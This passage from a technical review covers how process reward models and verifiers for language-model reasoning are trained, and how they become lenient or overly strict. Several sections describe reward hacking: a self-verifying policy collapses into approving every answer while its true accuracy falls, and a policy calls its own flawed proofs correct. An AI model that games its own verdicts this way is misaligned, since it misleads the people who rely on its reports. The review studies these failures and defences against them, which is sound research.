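The PRISM method of Agrawal and colleagues trains a PRM to compare two steps instead of judging each alone. Each training pair has a correct step y⁺ and a wrong step y⁻ that continue the same partial solution. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

where r is the PRM's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct step scores well above the wrong one, and it pushes the scores apart most strongly when the wrong step scores higher.

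Suppose the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 hard towards zero, although the order is already right. The paired loss only widens the gap between the two scores, which is what affects a policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. However, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the paired loss unchanged, the paired loss doesn't determine how many steps pass a fixed threshold.

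PRM800K's labels provided about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers paired the correct next step with a later step from the same solution and labelled the later one as wrong. In a correct version of the pen solution, step 1 gives 84 pens. The correct next step is "84 − 9 = 75", and the one labelled wrong might be "75 pens bring in £150", which is true but comes too early. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

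These pairs train the PRM to check whether a step follows from what is already written, as well as whether it is true. But they may also train it to reject correct solutions that skip a step.

PRISM's training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates well and moves on to closer ones. The researchers discard pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, because they consider them too difficult to learn from reliably, and the training stages they list also leave out near-ties. PRISM therefore excludes the pairs on which the PRM is most lenient. About 12,000 of the original pairs remained, and 132,000 of the enlarged set.

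The table shows the results on PRMBench:

| | FPR | TPR | TPR/FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 95.4% | 1.4 |
| Ordinary loss, enlarged set | 67.0% | 94.0% | 1.4 |
| Paired loss, original pairs | 61.1% | 92.4% | 1.5 |
| PRISM (paired loss, enlarged set, easy pairs first) | 47.1% | 87.3% | 1.9 |

False approvals fell by about a third, but false rejections nearly tripled, from 4.6% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues call this rise marginal. Balanced accuracy still rose from 63% to 70%, so PRISM did more than make the PRM stricter. The researchers also varied the threshold and found that PRISM offered a better trade-off between the two errors than the original PRM.

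Their theoretical argument for the paired loss is less convincing. It assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, the paired loss raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong steps by the same amount. At a fixed threshold, that would increase the TPR, but the measured TPR fell.

The improvement also depends on the type of error. On PRMBench's own scale, scores rose from 55.0 to 66.0 for circular reasoning and from 57.7 to 62.4 for missing prerequisites, but fell from 78.5 to 75.6 for false claims stated with great confidence. Training on steps that come too early seems to help most with errors in how steps depend on each other.

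On ProcessBench, where the errors are mistakes that policies made on their own, PRISM did no better overall and mostly replaced leniency with over-rejection. After the last training stage listed, the PRM found the first error in 2 to 6 percentage points more of the wrong solutions but passed 3 to 13 points fewer of the correct ones. (The paper appears to swap the labels of these two rates, since its text says that the TPR fell.) Balanced F1 rose by less than a point on GSM8K and fell slightly on the other three parts.

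The researchers also used both PRMs as rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with PRISM reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original PRM, but it did slightly worse on olympiad problems (4.0% against 5.0%). They don't report the policy's accuracy before training, so it isn't clear how much either PRM helped.

### Teaching a model to write critiques

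A generative verifier needs examples of critiques as well as labels. To make ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K, and kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 labelled steps, and trained four reasoning models on them. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version beat a discriminative PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 training labels in PRM800K.

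About 92% of the steps in these critiques are correct, an even greater imbalance than in PRM800K. Yet ThinkPRM-7B approves fewer wrong steps on PRMBench than the Qwen PRM does. One possible reason is that about half of the critiques concern wrong solutions, so a model that approved every step would often fail to reproduce the full critique. The model also learns to write out a check, which it couldn't learn from labels alone.

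However, the filter compares only verdicts, so a critique passes even if it just restates a correct step and approves it. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious critiques may remain. Stricter checking also doesn't explain all of the improvement. The smallest model gained over 70 points of F1, but many of its critiques before training had contained no usable verdict. ThinkPRM is also more likely to reject a step after rejecting an earlier one, so one false rejection can lead to others.

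Tang and colleagues did without human step labels. Their method, SCRIT, needs only problems with known answers and several solutions to each. They compared three ways for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to produce critiques for its own training:

- In direct critique, the model sees only the problem and the solution.
- In bug injection, the model inserts an error into a correct solution and then critiques the result.
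- In reference-based critique, the model first analyses a correct solution to the same problem. It then checks the other solution step by step until it finds an error, and writes a correction.

The reference solution is available only while the model produces the critiques, so the critic has to work without it during training and afterwards. The table shows the results with up to 170,000 training examples. The first measure is whether the critic ends with a correct solution, and the second is F1 for identifying the first error.

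| Training critiques | Correct solution after critique | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Direct | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Bug injection | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Reference-based | 58.3% | 45.1 |

Tang and colleagues found that direct critiques often agreed blindly with wrong solutions, so a model trained on them would learn to do the same. They base this explanation on individual cases, not a measured false positive rate. Bug injection failed because the model kept inserting similar, simple errors, such as arithmetic slips and confused variables.

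*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) creates better artificial errors by changing one step in a chain of logical deductions that a program has verified. The program checks that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, then recalculates the later steps as if it were true. This gives the exact location of the error and plausible consequences. But training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 such examples only raised its average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2. Even with exact labels, artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes that policies make in mathematics.

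Reference-based critiques can also rubber-stamp reasoning steps. Tang and colleagues found some that approved every intermediate step and then rejected the last one because the answer differed from the reference. To filter these out, they had the model check each correction without the reference and kept the critique only if the correction passed. Although this check is itself a direct critique, the kind that tends to agree blindly, it removed nearly half of the examples. Without it, first-error F1 was three points lower.

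The filter kept 92% of the critiques of GSM8K solutions but only 27% of those for olympiad problems, so the training data leans towards easier problems. The share of cases in which the critic reached a correct solution rose from 39.7% to 50.0% when it critiqued deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% when it critiqued the base model's own solutions, perhaps because many of those were already correct.

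### Rewarding only the verdict on the whole solution

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained verifiers using only labels for whole solutions. In their method, TIPS, the verifier reasons in writing, labels each step and then judges the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if that judgement is right and 0 if not. Training with GRPO then makes everything in the verifier's more successful responses more likely, including the step labels, although nothing checks them directly.

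The idea is that a verifier which finds the error is more likely to judge the whole solution correctly. Fan and colleagues support it with a lower bound on what the verifier's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Here Z is the written reasoning, Y is the set of true step labels, D is whether the solution is correct, and R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it reasons. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning contains about the step labels. The bound on the right is the uncertainty about D before the reasoning, minus the uncertainty associated with the verifier's error rate, Pₑ, and minus any uncertainty about D that would remain if the step labels were known.

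Suppose a verifier starts with no idea whether a solution is correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and ends up wrong in 11% of cases, which leaves 0.5 bits. If the step labels fully determine whether the solution is correct, the verifier's reasoning contains at least 0.5 bits of information about the steps.

Half a bit of information isn't enough to locate an error. Finding out for certain whether a solution contains a wrong step provides at most one bit, and identifying which of ten equally likely steps is wrong takes another 3.3 bits. The bound therefore permits a verifier that can detect that a solution is wrong but can't locate the error, so the case for TIPS depends on the experiments.

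Results are strong for some models. With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the balanced F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. The model scored 80.0 on the Omni-MATH part, which requires finding the first error in at least two thirds of the wrong solutions, even if the verifier passes every correct one.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, kept improving at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong. Written reasoning also seems essential. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench in the first pass through the training data when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 0.7 when it output only labels.

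On tasks where agents use tools, the average gains were 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

Khalifa and colleagues had less success with labels for whole solutions. They kept critiques whose verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer, and got a clearly worse verifier than with step labels, despite having twice as many critiques. Their training only imitated the critiques that passed, including any wrong step labels in them. TIPS also makes unsuccessful responses less likely, and it keeps drawing new responses from the model as it learns. These differences in training may explain the different results, but the base models and data also differed.

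### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains a verifier to check a policy's solutions. The verifier accepts a solution or rejects it with feedback. After a rejection, the policy revises the solution and the verifier checks it again, for up to 20 rounds.

Leniency is harmful here because the loop ends at the first acceptance. Revision raised an untrained verifier's scores from round to round, but the solutions' accuracy stayed flat.

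Their method, self-trained verification (STV), uses one model under two prompts. The teacher sees the problem, the policy's solution and the reference solution. The student sees only the problem and the policy's solution. Training has four stages:

1. The policy attempts a training problem.
2. The student writes a verdict and feedback.
3. The teacher, which can see the reference, assigns its own probabilities to what the student could write.
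4. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The full objective also includes a reward for correct verdicts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^{\star}(\cdot \mid x,y,y^{\star})\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

Here x is the problem, y is the policy's solution and y* is the reference solution. V_θ is the student and V* is the teacher, each a probability distribution over possible verdicts and feedback. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The last term, weighted by λ, is the loss for wrong verdicts.

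Suppose the student is checking the pen solution and has written, "The shop had 84 pens and gave away 9, which leaves". The reference gives 75, so the teacher gives 75 a higher probability than 73 as the continuation. The student then learns to write 75 where it would otherwise have copied the error. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates complete critiques by the teacher, so it never learns to continue a poor critique of its own.

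Wu and Raghunathan tested STV with Qwen3-8B as both the policy and the starting point for the verifier, and kept the policy fixed during the main test. They used about 150 competition problems that the policy solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts (the hard set) and about 150 that it solved in none of them (the hardest set).

After the final round, Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier scored 27.4% on the hard set and 5.5% on the hardest. With an untrained verifier, it scored 20.6% on the hard set, so STV improved accuracy there by a third, less than the doubling described in the paper's introduction. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8% and 2.7% without a verifier.

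Other ways of training the verifier did much worse. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only slightly, and supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques didn't help. Adding a reward based on GPT-5.2's grades of the feedback also had little effect.

The reward for verdicts may have done so little because of the choice of problems. If fewer than a fifth of the attempts are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is right more than 80% of the time, and finding the errors can add little to its reward. This imbalance is the opposite of the one in PRM800K's steps, and it encourages over-rejection instead of leniency.

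Supervised fine-tuning failed in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments but led to improvement in SCRIT, which also trained on reference-based critiques. Differences in setup may explain this, since Tang and colleagues filtered their critiques, trained a model nine times as large and tested single critiques instead of a long loop. Wu and Raghunathan do not claim that supervised fine-tuning is worse in general.

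### Better verdicts or better feedback

Wu and Raghunathan also compared the verifiers' precision at equal coverage, where coverage is the share of solutions a verifier has accepted by a given round. STV's precision was about three to five times that of the untrained verifier. It rose as STV accepted more solutions over more rounds, while the untrained verifier's precision didn't improve.

This doesn't mean that STV reduced the FPR by the same factor. Good feedback helps the policy write more correct solutions, which raises precision even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Two other experiments help separate these effects.

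In one experiment, the researchers replaced all verdicts with the correct ones and varied only the feedback. On the hard set, feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with telling the policy only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. STV's feedback added another 3.2 points. In the other experiment, the verifier chose among independent samples, with no revision by the policy. STV chose better than the untrained verifier for all three versions of the policy, so its verdicts had improved as well.

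The published critiques are less impressive than these scores. In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The policy took the limit to be the average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010 instead of 1347. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but STV rejected it and identified the false assumption.

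A verifier can evidently become less lenient without always finding the error. In a problem about a slow watch, STV rightly rejected the answer but gave an incoherent reason. It marked the policy's elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect, then gave 140 hours as the correct value. Elsewhere, its only objection was that the counting was incomplete.

The method also worked for smaller verifiers and for science questions. With a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 26.4% on the hard set, almost as high as with the larger verifier. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% with no verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with STV.

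The trained verifier can also improve the policy. Wu and Raghunathan further trained a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, this time inside the loop with the verifier's weights fixed. Its accuracy on first attempts at the hard set, before any verification, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Having the policy verify itself during training also produced much of this kind of gain.

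### How a teacher can miss errors and still be useful

STV depends on models finding errors more easily when they can see a correct solution. But Srivatsa and colleagues found that models often named the wrong step even when given a reference solution, and Tang and colleagues' critics sometimes approved every step despite having one.

These findings are compatible because a teacher only has to be better than its student. The reference still raised most models' scores in those experiments, and training can pass that advantage on to the student even if the teacher often fails.

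The tasks also differ. Srivatsa and colleagues gave credit only for identifying the exact step, while STV needs a correct verdict and feedback that helps the policy. A teacher can reject a solution that gives £146 when the reference gives £150 before finding the subtraction error. Its verdict can therefore be reliable even if its explanation is poor.

What the student learns depends on the kind of critique the teacher usually writes. If the critique says that 84 − 9 is 75, the student can learn to do the subtraction. If it says only that the answer should be £150, the student can't work that out without solving the problem, so it can learn only to be more likely to judge similar solutions wrong. Training on the second kind of critique might explain why STV's critiques are vaguer, but Wu and Raghunathan didn't measure how often the teacher located the error.

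Filtering solves part of this problem. SCRIT discards critiques whose corrections fail a check, and ThinkPRM discards those that disagree with human step labels. STV has no such filter, although its reward for correct verdicts works against a teacher that approves wrong solutions.

### When training isn't worth it

Trained verifiers can be too strict, as PRISM was on ProcessBench, GenPRM-7B on PRMBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on Hard2Verify. STV's main tests used only problems that the policy rarely solves, so they provide little evidence of how often STV would reject correct solutions to easier problems.

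A verifier may also fail outside the subject it was trained on. Khalifa and colleagues used PRMs trained on mathematics to choose among answers to physics questions. Their discriminative PRM became substantially less accurate when choosing among 32 samples. ThinkPRM did 8% better, so written critiques seem to carry over to new subjects more easily than bare scores.

The most serious objection is that a newer general model may do better without any special training. Fan and colleagues compared both kinds on ProcessBench:

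| Verifier | Labels used in verifier training | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM-14B | Human step labels | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | None | 63.8 |
| Same model, trained with SCAN | Estimated step labels | 61.7 |
| Same model, trained with ImplicitPRM | Whole solutions (197,000) | 41.5 |
| Same model, trained with TIPS | Whole solutions (3,200) | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
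| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, trained with TIPS | Whole solutions (3,200) | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

ThinkPRM-14B scored lower than a model less than a third of its size that had no verifier training. ThinkPRM-14B was built on an older base model, so the result shows how quickly a particular verifier can become outdated, but it doesn't show that the training was useless. A developer could apply the same training to a newer model.

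The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are more informative because all the methods use the same base model. SCAN and ImplicitPRM train discriminative PRMs, and both did worse than prompting the model for a critique. TIPS, which keeps the written reasoning, did almost 14 points better than prompting. The choice of training method can therefore matter more than whether a developer trains the verifier at all.

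Even a large improvement in finding errors may make little practical difference. Fan and colleagues had verifiers choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five mathematics benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 67.8% accuracy, and a perfect verifier would have reached 78.1%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 reached 72.8% without training and 73.3% with TIPS, a gain of half a point, compared with 25 points on ProcessBench. A verifier choosing among eight solutions only has to rank a correct one first, and the untrained model could often do that without locating the errors in the others.

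## Training a policy to verify itself

Training the policy to check its own work avoids the need to train, store and run a second model as a verifier, but the same weights then produce both the answers and the verdicts. If the reward depends on those verdicts, it can rise either because the answers improve or because the policy becomes more lenient in judging them.

Suppose a policy gets 30 out of 100 answers right, and approves 90% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. It then approves 62 answers. If its accuracy rises to 40% at the same approval rates, it approves 66. If it instead starts approving every answer, the number rises to 100, although its answers are no better.

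The two routes also appear in the mathematics. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a policy with weights θ gives the answer y to a problem x, and let ρ_θ(x, y) be the score that the same weights give that answer. The expected reward is J, and its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, has two terms:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \rho_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

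The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the policy already gives. The second term is zero when the verifier is a separate model whose weights stay fixed.

GRPO and similar algorithms treat each score as a fixed number, so they follow only the first term of the gradient. But every update changes the shared weights and can make the verdicts more lenient as a side effect. More lenient verdicts raise the reward, so the training signal doesn't correct the change.

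### Collapse into approving everything

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B to follow instructions, not to work through mathematical steps. A typical prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which the verifier answered separately. A response earned the full reward if it passed every item and partial credit if it passed only some.

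Dash and colleagues measured the real effect with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. When the policy verified itself without any safeguards, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, even though the measured reward improved. They call this "always-yes collapse", because the verifier ends up approving almost every item whether or not the answer satisfies it.

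They give two reasons for the collapse. First, the policy and verifier share the same weaknesses, so the verifier may be most overconfident about the kinds of answer the policy tends to write. Second, the shared weights allow the two routes to a higher reward described above.

But uniform approval doesn't fully explain the result. GRPO learns only from differences between rewards, so if every answer gets the maximum reward, the policy should stop improving but not get worse. A fall of almost 19 points suggests that the verifier gave worse answers higher rewards at some stage, or that the updates damaged the model in another way. A KL penalty, which the runs lacked, might have slowed the decline by keeping the model close to its starting point.

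Another run used a frozen copy of the initial policy as the verifier. After 200 steps, the policy scored 73.83%, almost the same as its starting score, so it avoided the collapse but did not improve. This is good evidence that updating the verifier along with the policy caused the harm, although the two runs had different lengths.

### Keeping a shared verifier strict

Dash and colleagues' remedies begin with several verdicts on each checklist item, which reduces random error in the reward. They then add two kinds of training for the verifier and a penalty:

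- **Labelled examples.** The model practises on answers and checklist items with known labels, which give it a standard of correctness independent of its own verdicts.
- **Replayed examples.** The model also practises on answers that it wrote during training. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the verdicts approved it and as failed if at most 37.5% did. With eight verdicts, that means six or more approvals, or three or fewer. The researchers leave out the cases in between.
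- **A penalty on approvals.** If an answer fails at least one checklist item, training makes the approvals given to that answer less likely.

The replayed labels come from the model's own votes, so they can't correct an error it makes nearly every time. If six of eight verdicts wrongly approve an item, the model trains on that approval as if it were correct. Only the labelled examples provide an independent check.

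The penalty is also imprecise. Suppose the answer about Paris has three good bullet points but includes the word "travel". It fails one item, so the penalty also discourages the correct approvals of the other two. This may be why a heavier penalty gave worse results. The table shows these results next to those with separate verifiers:

| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
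| None (initial policy) | 0 | 73.89% |
| **The policy itself** | | |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
| Same, with penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| Replayed examples added | 100 | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 100 | 77.02% |
| **A separate model with fixed weights** | | |
| Copy of the initial policy | 200 | 73.83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 200 | 82.41% |
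| gpt-oss-120B | 200 | 84.00% |

With all the safeguards, self-verification gained about three points. It did better than the fixed copy, but the fixed copy had no labelled examples to learn from. The safeguarded runs also lasted only 100 steps, a quarter of the time over which the unprotected policy declined, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would prevent a collapse in longer training. Some differences between settings are less than a point, which could be noise on a benchmark of this size.

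The larger gains came from stronger verifiers, though these weren't especially strict. When Dash and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20B on the initial policy's answers, it approved 87% of the requirements the answers met and 28% of those they didn't. The policy still improved by 8.5 points in 200 steps. This fits the model of Rad and colleagues, since the verifier favoured correct work. Leniency that grows during training is more dangerous than constant leniency.

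### Training both roles on test results

A developer can remove the reward for leniency by grading the policy's verdicts against known results. The model then earns one reward for solving problems and another for judging solutions. Zhou and colleagues list two examples of such joint training, *RL Tango* (2025) by Zha, Gao and colleagues and *V1* (2026) by Singh, Li and colleagues. *V1* describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to write programs and compare them.

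The model in *V1* sees two of its own programs for the same problem and rates both. Singh and colleagues chose pairs because models often give nearly every solution top marks when they judge one at a time. In one example, the model gave 12 of 16 programs 10 out of 10, though only four of the 16 were correct, so the scores weren't enough to identify the correct ones. Comparing the programs in pairs led to a correct choice.

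Automated tests establish which programs are correct. The ratings are converted to scores v between 0 and 1, and the reward for judging a pair of programs A and B is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\,\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

Here yᵢ is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The indicator **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a score more than 0.2 from the truth earns nothing.

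A wrong program earns no reward even if the model approves it, so the model can't gain from leniency as the unprotected instruction-following model did. But the paper describes two other failures that its design has to prevent.

In the first, the verifier gives every program a score of 0.5. Without the 0.2 limit, this would earn half the maximum reward whether or not the program was correct. If half the programs are correct, a verifier that can't tell them apart can't do better on average. The limit reduces the reward for a score of 0.5 to zero.

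In the second failure, the policy starts writing empty or obviously broken programs because they are easy to judge, so the reward for judging rises as the programs get worse. This is a third way shared training can raise the reward, and it doesn't involve leniency. Singh and colleagues prevent it by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

That rule could make the model lenient when it has to decide whether any of several programs is good enough, though this would matter little for choosing the best one. Each pair contains at least one correct program. Giving every program full marks earns half of the reward on a mixed pair, the same as rejecting everything, but it earns the whole reward when both programs are correct, where rejecting everything earns none. The verifier also never trains on two wrong programs, so it might learn to treat at least one as correct.

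After joint training, the model chose a correct program from 16 candidates 53.9% of the time on LiveCodeBench-v5, a benchmark of 279 programming problems, compared with 47.4% for a version that had learned to judge programs one at a time. The advantage was about seven percentage points on two other benchmarks. Every method had the same training budget of eight samples per problem, which joint training split equally between writing and judging programs.

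The jointly trained model also wrote better programs on its first attempt. It scored 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points higher on the three benchmarks than a model that used all eight samples for writing. It still did better when both models used the same procedure to compare their programs, but part of this advantage came from its better programs. The results therefore show that joint training improves the whole process, but not how much it reduces false approvals.

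Singh and colleagues' main version, which trained the verifier on the model's current programs, did better on all three benchmarks than a version that used programs the model had written before training began. A verifier that stays fixed while the policy learns may have a similar weakness, because the policy's errors change. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on older models' solutions generalise poorly to those of newer models.

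Updating both roles together keeps the verifier current. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. The test results in *V1* provide an independent criterion. Most mathematical proofs have no equivalent because they are written in ordinary language and cannot be run like code.

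### Teaching a policy to judge its own proofs

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier and then used its verdicts to train the policy. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each solution and then give it the same score as the mathematicians had.

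A verifier can earn this reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing errors that aren't there. The researchers therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. With this check added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

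Shao and colleagues then trained a policy to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. When the policy had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Yet it could improve its proofs when it received the verifier's analysis as feedback. The paper reports this as an observation, without error rates.

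To make the policy's self-assessments more accurate, they trained it to write a proof followed by an analysis and a score for its own work. The reward, for a response in the right format, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m is the quality of the self-analysis, also judged by the verifier. The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming that m is 1:

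| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy can't raise its reward by becoming more lenient, because the score it gives its own proof counts only if it agrees with the verifier's. If the policy detects that a proof is wrong, it gets more reward for reporting this than for calling the proof correct. It gets still more for fixing the proof, so the reward encourages it to look for errors before it finishes.

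The formula doesn't make the policy especially strict, though. Suppose the policy estimates that the verifier will score its proof 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The second part of the reward then averages 0.24p if the policy labels the proof correct and 0.24(1 − p) if it labels the proof wrong. Labeling the proof correct therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above one half, even if there is a 40% chance that the proof is wrong.

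The policy can also inherit the verifier's leniency. If the verifier passes a certain kind of flawed proof, the policy earns the full reward for writing such proofs and calling them correct. Shao and colleagues try to limit this by retraining the verifier on the policy's new proofs. At first, experts labelled these with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

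1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verification step checks every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine problem, the proof gets a label of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

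Repeated analyses can catch errors that a single one would miss. But if they all miss an error, the flawed proof gets a label of 1, and training teaches the verifier to approve similar proofs. Shao and colleagues report that, in quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

The final model both writes and checks proofs. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved as it revised them using its own assessments. The proofs it scored highest were also better than average. However, the trained verifier graded the proofs in both comparisons, and the model had learned to agree with that verifier. Any mistakes they share would make the model's self-assessments look more accurate than they are.

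The model's competition results are more independent evidence because experts marked the proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. It started with 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Self-verification can evidently support excellent results with this much repetition, but the scores don't measure how often a single check approves a wrong proof.

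### The closest comparison with a trained verifier

Neither *V1* nor *DeepSeekMath-V2* compares two policies that differ only in whether they verify themselves. Wu and Raghunathan come closer, having trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter policy in their loop of feedback and revision. One version received feedback from the STV verifier, which had learned from reference solutions and whose weights stayed fixed. The other wrote its own feedback.

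The table shows accuracy on difficult competition problems, averaged over the hard and hardest sets. The first results column is for the first attempt, and the second is for the answer after 20 rounds of verification and revision.

| How the policy was trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Same, then continuing from the first half of reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
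| Same, then with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Same, then with the STV verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Self-verification achieved most of the STV verifier's improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, with 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts and 9.0 of the 12.9 points gained after 20 rounds. It also did slightly better than training on partial reference solutions, although it used no reference solutions at any stage. The extra training time can't explain these gains, because continuing ordinary training for just as long brought no improvement.

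The policy didn't collapse into approving everything, probably because the researchers based its reward on whether its last answer matched the known answer, not on its own verdicts. If the policy approved a wrong solution, the process ended early and it received no reward. Leniency therefore reduced the reward, whereas it increased the reward in the unprotected instruction-following run.

The STV verifier leads by 1.4 points on first attempts and 3.9 points after 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the larger gap to better feedback, whose benefits accumulate. They give no significance test for either gap, and the test sets contain only about 300 problems in total. The gap after 20 rounds also combines two effects, because the policy received different feedback both in training and during the test.

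The comparison doesn't measure leniency directly either. Some of the gain from 29.8% to 39.4% could reflect better revision instead of more accurate verdicts, because a policy trained inside the loop may learn to use feedback better without becoming a better verifier. Wu and Raghunathan note that the policy with only ordinary training had never learned to use feedback and benefited more from choosing among new samples than from revising its work.

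Two of their smaller tests used separate verifiers with no verification training. In one, the policy that had finished ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better when it checked itself than when it was checked by the original Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. In the other, verifiers with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters were no more useful to the original 8-billion-parameter policy than its own checks. Using different weights was therefore not enough to improve the results, although the separate verifiers in both tests were probably weaker at solving the problems.

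### What "separate" can mean

A verifier can be separate from the policy in five ways:

- It can have different weights, even if it began as a copy of the policy.
- It can come from a different starting model, with different knowledge and habits.
- It can stay frozen while the policy learns, so that the policy's updates don't change its verdicts.
- It can learn from a different training signal, such as expert scores for proofs.
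- It can have access to reference solutions, either during training or when it gives a verdict.

These differences have different effects. Freezing the verifier prevents it from becoming more lenient during the policy's training, but it also preserves any leniency that it already has. A different starting model may not share the policy's mistakes. Reference solutions can help a verifier recognise errors that neither model would find alone. The table shows which differences were present in each comparison:

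| Self-verifying policy compared with | Weights | Starting model | Frozen | Training signal | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy of the initial policy (Soft-SVeRL, no safeguards) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss models (Soft-SVeRL) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original Qwen3-8B, in testing only | Yes | No | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| STV verifier, while the policy trains | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
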